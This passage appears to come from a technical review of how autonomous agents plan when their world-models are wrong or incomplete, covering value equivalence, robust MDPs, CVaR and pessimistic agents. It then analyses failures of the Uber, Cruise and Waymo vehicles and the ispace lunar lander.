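These errors are large, since reaching a goal earns a bonus of only 1. Refining a sampled plan with gradients did not make the overestimate noticeably worse than sampling alone, although one might expect a more aggressive optimiser to find more of the model's mistakes. The planner that used gradients without a sampled start overestimated the most at the two longer horizons, by a small margin.

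Younger attributes the overestimate to how the model learned the value of the situation at the end of a plan. The training was designed to favour the better actions in the data, so that the planner could outperform the behaviour it learned from. If Younger is right, most of the overestimate was in the model before any planner searched it. All the plans would then share much of the same error, and adding 2 to every plan's estimated value doesn't change which plan looks best. The overestimate was larger at longer horizons, but Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so the horizon may not be the cause.

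The two sampling planners had mixed results when they searched harder, drawing 128 times as many sequences. On the easier task, one planner's violation rate rose from 23 to 24 percent of runs, and its average return rose from 0.87 to 1.15. The other's violation rate rose from 18 to 26 percent, and its average return fell from 0.98 to 0.94. On the harder task, both planners' returns rose and their violation rates hardly changed.

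The measurements of optimism provide little evidence about crashes. Younger used only steps that came at least 299 steps before the end of a run, so that the rewards still to come would carry little weight. About two thirds of the violations happened within the first 300 steps, so those runs contributed almost nothing to the averages. The study also covers only two tasks, with one trained model per setting.

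The same models were much better at recognising danger than at predicting reward. They also estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, and 93 to 98 percent of each planner's violations came soon after a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. The robot carried on because it had no fallback. However, the hazards were known, and the robot's sensors measured the distance to them.

### When a crude model is good enough

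An agent needs its model only to choose well, and a model can do that while being wrong about most of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to every state. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if

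$$r_\pi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v(s')] = \tilde r_\pi(s) + \gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}[v(s')]$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. The left side is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state in one model, and the right side is the same sum in the other.

A crude sidewalk model that leaves out the street but uses the adjusted costs of 20 and 16 gives the same totals as the full model, as long as being in the street costs 100. If repairs become more expensive and that cost rises to 200, the full model gives 30 and 18, while the crude one still gives 20 and 16. Models that are equivalent for one value function need not be equivalent for another. Grimm and colleagues show that adding to the sets of policies and functions rules out more and more models until only the true one remains.

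They also prove that *maximum likelihood* training, the usual way of training a model, can miss a good one. It picks the model that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. If the model has limited capacity, it may use that capacity for details that don't affect the decision, even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists.

Suppose the robot's model is so small that its predictions can depend on only one fact, either the robot's speed or whether there are crumbs on the sidewalk. Pigeons land on 70 percent of trips with crumbs and 30 percent of trips without. If the training data contain equal numbers of each kind of trip, using crumbs improves the log-likelihood about five times as much as using speed, because pigeons are common and slides are rare. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model that uses crumbs, which gives a slide the same probability, 0.06, at both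 speeds. This model scores a fast trip at $10 + 6 = 16$ and a slow one at $14 + 6 = 20$, so the robot drives fast. The model that uses speed predicts the observed events less well, but it correctly scores the fast trip at 20 and the slow one at 16.

So a more accurate or detailed model can lead to worse decisions. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to plan in board and video games without having to predict what the board or screen would look like.

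The argument has a serious limit for risk-aware agents. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), considers models that give every policy its true expected value. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) proved that the best policy in such a model is guaranteed to be best in reality only for agents that rank policies by expected value. If a slide adds 40, the crude sidewalk model assigns a fixed 14 to a fast trip and 14.8 to a slow one, so even a robot that minimises CVaR at the 10 percent level drives fast. It would drive slowly if the model included the slides.

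Kastner and colleagues show that the loss can grow with the agent's caution. For a risk measure that ignores the best share $\varepsilon$ of cases, they construct a problem in which planning with a model that gets every expected value right leads to a loss of at least $\varepsilon$ times the largest total reward the agent could collect. CVaR at the 10 percent level ignores the best 90 percent of cases, so the loss is at least 90 percent of that total.

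Wang and colleagues raise the related concern that a model trained to preserve what matters for a task may drop facts that matter for safety. A value-equivalent model need not represent a harm that the training reward leaves out.

A model that reproduces the whole distribution of returns for every policy would work for any risk measure, but Kastner and colleagues found that learning one is impractical. They instead match a chosen set of statistics, such as the mean and variance. This allows a much simpler model, but the designer has to decide before training which risk measures the agent will use.

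## Planning when the probabilities themselves may be wrong

A designer who distrusts a probability estimate can use a range instead of a single number. The designer of the sidewalk robot, for example, might replace the 0.10 probability of a slide on a fast trip with a range, and have the robot pick the speed that does best if the true probability is as bad as the range allows.

### Known odds and doubtful odds

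In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the odds are known, from *uncertainty*, where nobody knows them. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which most people treat the two differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When people can bet on either red or black for the same prize, most choose red. When they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", which is certain to cover 60 balls.

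No single probability of black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. An agent that minimises expected cost can't make both choices, even if it is unsure of the probability, because only the mean of its distribution over that probability affects what it chooses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does fit, *maximin expected utility*. The agent keeps a set of probability models, scores each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them, and takes the action with the highest score. There may be no black balls, so a bet on black has a worst-case chance of 0, against one third for red. "Red or yellow" has a worst-case chance of one third, against two thirds for "black or yellow". The rule therefore chooses red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, which are the popular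 answers.

### The robust Bellman equation

A *robust MDP* applies this rule to a sequence of choices. It replaces the transition function with an ambiguity set. If $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the plausible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

Suppose again that a slide adds 40 to the cost of a trip, and that the designers think its probability could be as high as 0.15 at high speed and 0.04 at low speed:

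| | Fast | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated slide probability | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost | 14 | 14.8 |
| Highest plausible slide probability | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Worst-case expected cost | 16 | 15.6 |

The estimates favour the fast trip, but the robust robot drives slowly. This approach is much less cautious than judging each speed by its worst outcome, since the robot still expects most trips to go well. It chooses the slow trip only if the upper limit of the fast range is more than 0.10 above that of the slow range. With an upper limit of 0.06 at low speed, the slow trip would score 16.4 and the robot would drive fast, because poor knowledge of the safer option lowers that option's score.

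The equation allows the worst distribution for each state and action independently. Researchers call a set of distributions that permits this *rectangular*, and they usually choose one because other sets are very hard to work with. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that with a general set, even evaluating one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that with a rectangular set, some optimal policy always takes one fixed action in each state. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the usual method, applying a Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, has no counterpart for non-rectangular sets.

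A policy that ignores the past can guarantee much less than one that uses it. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, an agent returns to the same fork every second step. One branch leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The best policy that ignores the past is to toss a coin at every visit, which guarantees a value of about 2.37. An agent that tosses the coin once, sees where it ends up and then always takes the good branch is guaranteed about 4.29.

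The set becomes rectangular if each branch can be bad independently of the other. It then includes a model in which both branches are bad, so the guaranteed value drops to zero, even though the designers knew that exactly one branch was bad.

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, explains the difference as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst probabilities for the agent. When each state and action has its own set of possible probabilities, the opponent chooses after seeing the agent's action. A common compromise uses one set per state, and the opponent must choose before seeing the action, which generally leads to less cautious policies.

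### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

An agent that minimises CVaR already guards against some errors in its probabilities, although its model contains only one estimate of each. The CVaR of a cost $Z$ at level $\alpha$ is also

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

Here an imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight $\xi$. No weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. At the 10 percent level, the largest weight is 10. For a fast trip, the adversary can raise the probability of a slide from 0.10 to 1, which gives an expected cost of 50. For a slow trip, it can raise the probability only from 0.02 to 0.20, which gives $0.20 \times 54 + 0.80 \times 14 = 22$. These are the same scores the robot got by averaging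 its worst ten trips in a hundred.

Chow and colleagues proved a version of this result for sequences of decisions. The proof does not depend on their planning algorithm, which later turned out to fail. The adversary may change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its factors along any path must not exceed $1/\alpha$. In the example where damage costs 1,000 and happens only if two safeguards fail, each with probability 0.10, the adversary can use its whole factor of 10 to make the first failure certain. The second failure keeps its probability of 0.10, so the expected cost is 100, which is the static CVaR. Nested CVaR corresponds to an adversary that gets a new factor of 10 at each step, so it can make both failures certain and raise the expected cost to 1,000. This second adversary's ambiguity set is rectangular, so an ordinary robust MDP can be as pessimistic as nested CVaR.

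*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the model and a plain average to chance within each model, which keeps Knight's two categories separate. Suppose the designers think the probability of a slide is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 at high speed, and 0 or 0.04 at low speed. The means are still 0.10 and 0.02, so an agent that averages over everything drives fast. An agent that takes CVaR at the 50 percent level over the models considers only the worse half of them for each speed. It scores high speed at 16 and low speed at 15.6, where lower is better, so it drives slowly. Queeney and Benosman prove that this method is equivalent to guarding against an adversary who reweights the models. In practice, the designers don't have to search for the worst model during training.

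### Why reweighting can't bring back a deleted hazard

Dietterich concludes from the result for CVaR that acting conservatively makes an agent robust to errors in its transition probabilities, but this holds only for errors that a bounded multiplication can correct. If the designers deleted the slide, the robot drives fast at every level of CVaR, because the slide's probability is zero and the adversary can't raise it by multiplying. The same goes for Queeney and Benosman's agent if none of its models includes a slide.

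Treating a very unlikely outcome as impossible can matter even when the error in its probability is tiny. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a state that gives no reward but leads, with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The long-run average reward is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and 0 when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, so a model that rounds a small $\varepsilon$ down to zero underestimates it. Rounding down can also cause an overestimate. If a robot receives a reward of 1 a day until it breaks down for good, any positive daily chance of a breakdown makes its long-run average 0, but a model that rounds that chance down to zero gives an average of 1.

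Some ambiguity sets can account for outcomes missing from the estimated model. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) uses *total variation*, which lets the adversary move up to a share $\rho$ of the probability from any outcomes to any state. Its worst-case formula includes the worst state in the whole problem, even if that state can't be reached from the current state under the estimated model.

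This would only partly help the sidewalk robot. Suppose the street is still on its list of states, but the model gives every action zero probability of leading there. With $\rho = 0.10$ at both speeds, the fast trip scores $10 + 0.10 \times 40 = 14$ and the slow one $14 + 0.10 \times 40 = 18$, so the robot drives fast. An equal allowance for surprises can't favour either speed, and Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" hazards had the same problem. Allowances of 0.15 for the fast trip and 0.04 for the slow one would give the right choice, but to pick those figures, a designer would already have to know that speed makes slides more likely.

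### Robust and ordinary planners compared

Shazman and colleagues tested their planner on an eight-by-eight frozen lake, where an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into a hole. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and otherwise slips sideways. Its model is right everywhere except next to holes, where it puts the chance of moving as intended too high by $\rho$. Both planners looked three steps ahead, and the averages below come from 1,000 runs each:

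| Model error $\rho$ | Robust planner's return | Ordinary planner's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the first row is a tie. In the last row, an error of 0.6 means that the model has no slipping at all beside the holes. The robust planner still collected almost 50% more than the ordinary one, but the researchers had given it the location and size of the model's errors. Even with that information, it collected less than half of the 0.249 that an ordinary planner collected with the true probabilities.

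In the other test, a cart balances a pole while crossing narrow strips of track where disturbances are stronger than the model assumes. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when the disturbances were mild. As they grew, the robust planner's performance stayed about the same, while the ordinary planner's dropped below it.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for robust planners in the Gambler's Problem. A gambler starts with 5 units, wins or loses each stake, and tries to reach 10. The planners prepared for one chance of winning each bet and then played with another. When the true chance was lower than planned for, the ordinary planner did badly and the robust planners did better. The paper attributes this to the robust planners making a series of small bets, while the ordinary planner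 stakes a lot at once.

That explanation conflicts with a classical result. Dubins and Savage proved in 1965 that when each bet is unfavourable, *bold play* is optimal. The gambler should stake everything, or as much as it takes to reach the goal. From 5 units, this means a single bet that wins with probability $p$. A gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches 10 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \big(\frac{1-p}{p}\big)^5}.$$

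| Chance of winning each bet | One bet of 5 | Bets of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |

So a planner that believes the chance is 0.6 should bet small, which works badly if the true chance is 0.4. A planner that prepares for the worst should stake everything. The reported pattern of success makes sense if the paper has the two strategies reversed. Robustness also has a downside in this game. Staking everything wins 28 percentage points more often than small bets if the true chance is 0.4, but 28 points less often if it is 0.6. In a further test, Dam and colleagues did find that larger ambiguity sets helped when the odds were worse than planned and could hurt when they were better.

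The results on a smaller frozen lake are harder to interpret. When the true chance of slipping was 0.3, the ordinary planner reached the goal in 71 percent of runs with a model that left out slipping, but in only 10 percent with the correct model. A planner that does seven times better with a false model than with the true one probably hasn't searched well enough, so its failures are weak evidence about robustness. With the correct model, the best robust planner succeeded in 35 percent of runs. With the model that left out slipping, the best one succeeded in 72 percent, about the same as the ordinary planner.

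### When caution goes too far

Making the ambiguity set very large for safety can lead the robot to choose badly. If the slide probability could be anything from 0 to 1 at either speed, the robot again judges each speed by its worst trip, so it drives fast, or never leaves the depot if staying there is better than the worst fast trip. Dietterich notes that an adversary with no limit on its total changes often leads to very poor solutions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites an experimental study by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

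Robots in crowds face a version of this problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010 as the *freezing robot* problem. Suppose a pedestrian in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide may drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. After four seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere across the corridor, so a planner that guards against every possibility finds no safe way past and stops. Real pedestrians step aside for one another and for robots, so Trautman and Krause proposed predicting the movements of people and robot together, which lets the planner count on some cooperation. This more accurate model avoids the excessive caution, but it depends on people making room.

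One general reply is to limit how much can go wrong in total. Suppose a trip has ten stretches, each with an estimated slide probability of 0.02 that might really be 0.10. If all ten can have the higher probability, the expected loss from slides is $10 \times 0.10 \times 40 = 40$. If at most two can, it is $(2 \times 0.10 + 8 \times 0.02) \times 40 = 14.4$, compared with 8 under the original estimates. Mannor and colleagues showed that some limits of this kind keep planning tractable even though the set is no longer rectangular. Dietterich suggests solving the problem for several limits to see how much performance is lost as protection increases. The choice of limit needs a good justification, though, because a night of frost would make all ten stretches slippery at once.

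Shazman and colleagues plan for the worst case only in states where they doubt the model, and use ordinary averages elsewhere. This avoids needless caution in familiar states, but it requires a reliable way to tell where the model is weak.

More data can also shrink the set. If the designers saw slide rates of 10 and 2 percent over a hundred trips at each speed, the usual 95 percent upper limits would be about 0.15 and 0.04, as in the example. With the same rates over a thousand trips, the limits would be about 0.116 and 0.027. The worst-case costs would then be 14.6 for driving fast and 15.1 for driving slowly, so the robust robot would drive fast.

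On its own, though, the robot would never make those extra fast trips, because its caution keeps it at low speed. Cohen and Hutter raise a broader version of this objection to robust MDPs. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities are approximately known in every state, but to know them, someone must already have observed the failures that the agent is supposed to avoid.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

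Cohen and Hutter's own agent is meant to avoid harms that its designers can't specify. It starts with a large collection of world-models, each with some probability of being true, and updates those probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it does the following:

1. Take the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a chosen share $\beta$ of the total probability, such as 95 percent.
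2. Find the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of a *mentor*, such as a trusted person, from its current beliefs, and estimate how well the mentor would do.
4. Let the mentor choose the action if that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

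"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Its main safety result covers events that have never happened. For any such event in a chosen class, designers can set the agent's pessimism, $\beta$, high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never makes the event happen for the first time, even if the designers haven't named it.

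Suppose one of an agent's models is true, and another matches it exactly until a certain event happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change. If the true model has probability 0.90 and the other has 0.06, an agent with $\beta = 0.85$ considers only the true model. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ considers both, so it has a strong reason to avoid the event.

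The guarantee holds only if the true world is one of the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter can make this plausible by including every computable world, but then no real computer could run the agent. Zero-probability hazards are a problem here too, because a model that starts at zero probability stays there. The agent may also avoid new things that are harmless. For example, a delivery robot might refuse to cross a new bridge until the mentor had crossed it. If the mentor's crossing caused a disaster, the theorem would offer no protection.

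*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption that one model is exactly right. Each hypothesis is a set of possible worlds and may describe only part of what happens. For example, a hypothesis might say that slides occur on at most 4 percent of slow trips and leave everything else open. The agent plans for the worst world the hypothesis allows. When it learns something, it keeps track of how its plan would have done had events gone differently. This prevents reversals like those of the robot with the storm forecast. The theory still assumes that the real world belongs to at least one of the sets. A vague hypothesis easily meets that condition, but planning with it guarantees little, because the worst world it allows may be terrible whatever the agent does.

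### Noticing that the model has failed

An agent can also watch for signs that its model no longer fits, and stop or call for help when it sees them. This works only if the hazard shows up in the agent's observations before it does harm, and if stopping is safe.

Dietterich's group ran into the difficulty when they trained a program to recognise 54 groups of stream insects. The program had to assign every image to one of the 54, even a picture of a leaf. When the researchers had it reject images it was unsure about, it wrongly rejected more than 20 percent of the known insects and accepted the same share of novel objects. In a simpler test, a separate detector learned the letters A and B and had to flag all others. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to raise a false alarm on half of the familiar ones. If a sidewalk robot had a detector like this and met a new hazard on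 one trip in a thousand, it would stop needlessly about five hundred times for each real hazard.

Waiting for more evidence makes a change in probability easier to detect but delays detection. Suppose a worn tyre raises the probability of a slide at low speed from 0.02 to 0.10, and the robot compares its last fifty trips with the fifty before. On average, it would slide five times in the last fifty trips instead of once, so it would typically have about four extra slides before the comparison showed a clear change.

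In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) offers a reason why image recognition networks are poor at noticing new things. They learn the features that separate known categories, and an unfamiliar object stands out mainly because it lacks those features. A network would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because it doesn't use wings to identify elephants, but it might flag an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree as new. Dietterich expects large models trained on very broad data to help, because they have features for most things people know about, but he warns that what they have learned may be unreliable.

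He also wants systems to learn from near misses, including ones their records don't show. Suppose a self-driving car has to stay at least 2 m from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car measures more than 2 m and records a normal trip. To recognise the danger, it would have to work out where the pedestrian would have been if they hadn't jumped, which requires a model of how people react to cars.

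## Vehicles and a lunar lander whose models missed a hazard

Official and company reports describe four failures of autonomous machines, from 2018 to 2024, in enough detail to show the assumptions built into each machine's software and what the machine then did. The investigators wrote about software, maps and supervision, not decision models, so any diagnosis in terms of decision models is an interpretation of their findings.

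### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted where nearby objects would go. The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's past positions. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along it.

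This method had three weaknesses:

- Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict that someone would cross, but only from their measured motion, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
- Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions.

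The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
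| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

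Uber's limits on braking mattered as well as the pause. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was going at 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 m from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second. If it had started at once, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the second limit to 20, which would have brought the speed down to about 23 mph. (These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.)

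The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

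In terms of decision models, a framing the NTSB does not use, three faults combined. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so its predictions largely left out a common outcome. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it also discarded the evidence that she was moving, so it predicted her path wrongly even when she was in plain view. The braking rule, like a chance constraint, accounted for whether a collision would happen but not how severe it would be, so it gave no credit for a slower impact.

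Uber already knew about the hazard, because its operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained for this. After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere, kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second pause. It also allowed hard braking even when it could only soften a collision, left Volvo's system switched on, and put a second person in each car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

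### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 6 m. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which released a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) used that version in a study of the crash.

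The Cruise car had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, a Nissan, before they collided. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its planner did not account for what would happen if they collided. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, which was the last moment when braking could have prevented it. The Cruise car began to brake and steer away 0.25 seconds before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

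Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also said that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that deadline.

The worst error came after the impact. The software inferred where the car had been hit from the object's last tracked position. The laser sensors used for this detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact required the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

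The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and set off again less than 0.1 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never tracked them. After 5.8 seconds, a mismatch in the wheels' rotation triggered an immediate stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

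Exponent identified the misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause of the second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. It added that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

A simple expected-harm calculation, which is not part of Exponent's analysis, shows why acting on one best guess was dangerous. Suppose that blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm and moving off with a person under the car does 10,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The car had just hit an object that its software could not track reliably, so an estimate that low would have been very hard to justify. Once the software had classified the collision as a side impact, its response no longer took into account the possibility of dragging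 someone.

Cruise suspended its driverless service on October 26, two days after California suspended the company's permit. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 of its driverless systems and describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the impact. The company estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

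### The cost of hitting a pole

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Gizmodo gives its speed as 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
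- The car's perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo entered "not reported" as the cause. The Robot Report adds that, according to the company, the software update corrected an error that gave the pole the low score.

The filing does not define the score. If the score estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, the fault lay in the penalty for that outcome, not in the list of outcomes, their probabilities or the rule for choosing. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to steering around an object and 1 to hitting it. The planner will choose to hit the object even if it predicts the collision with certainty. A more cautious rule, such as minimizing CVaR or the worst-case penalty, would not help, because a certain penalty of 1 is still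 1 under either rule. If the penalty for hitting the object were 1,000, the planner would steer around it whenever the chance of a collision was above 0.5 percent.

Low scores are useful because a car that swerved around every plastic bag would endanger others. But a planner that uses them depends on the perception system to tell a bag from a pole.

Waymo updated the software in all 672 affected vehicles and added hard edges near poles to its maps. According to the filing, the collision required all four conditions, so correcting either the score or the map would have prevented it. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, and the fault may have gone unnoticed for two years because the conditions seldom occurred together.

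### A correct altitude reading that the software rejected

The Japanese company ispace tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon on April 26, 2023. The lander's software kept an estimate of its altitude and compared that estimate with sensor readings. A filter rejected any reading too far from the estimate, to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

ispace (2023) explains how this safeguard led to the crash. On its way to the landing site, the craft passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. As the newsletter Moon Monday notes, the laser rangefinder was right. But the gap between the reading and the estimate was larger than the software allowed for, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

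Around the scheduled landing time, the software's altitude estimate reached zero. The lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It ran out of fuel first and fell, hitting the surface at more than 200 mph, according to the Deccan Herald.

The company blamed the software and named a late change of landing site as a major contributing factor. It had moved the site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route.

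A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the route mattered. Suppose the sensor produces a false jump of 3 km on one descent in 1,000. Over ground where a real 3 km drop has a probability of one in a million, a sensor fault is a thousand times more likely than a drop, and the software should reject the reading. On a route that crosses a 3 km crater rim, the drop is almost certain, and the reading is about a thousand times more likely to be right than wrong. A filter that was sensible for one route could therefore cause a crash on another. ispace did not describe the failure in terms of probabilities, but this interpretation fits its account. The software detected that its estimate differed from the sensor reading, but it attributed the difference to a sensor fault and had no way to reverse that decision.

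ispace said it would revise the software and simulate more of the terrain before its next missions. Its second lander also crashed, in June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports that the company's investigations found problems with the craft's speed and an altitude sensor.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

US recall filings include a field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in two filings in 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident on April 20, when an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo does not explain why, but the software might have underestimated the chance that the water was too deep, or the harm of driving into it. As an interim measure, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and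 places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

The defect description in the second filing, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), does give a cause for some events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the May events to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

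These explanations point to different faults in a decision model, although the filing does not use those terms. If the software does not recognise a construction zone, the workers and equipment that may be there do not affect its plan. If it recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard, its estimates of the hazards' relative severity or probability are wrong. Waymo's update addressed both faults by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight and making cars slow down when they might be in one. The company began resuming freeway service on June 25.

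The problem came back in the autumn. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. The state's motor vehicle department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended its freeway rides nationwide the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

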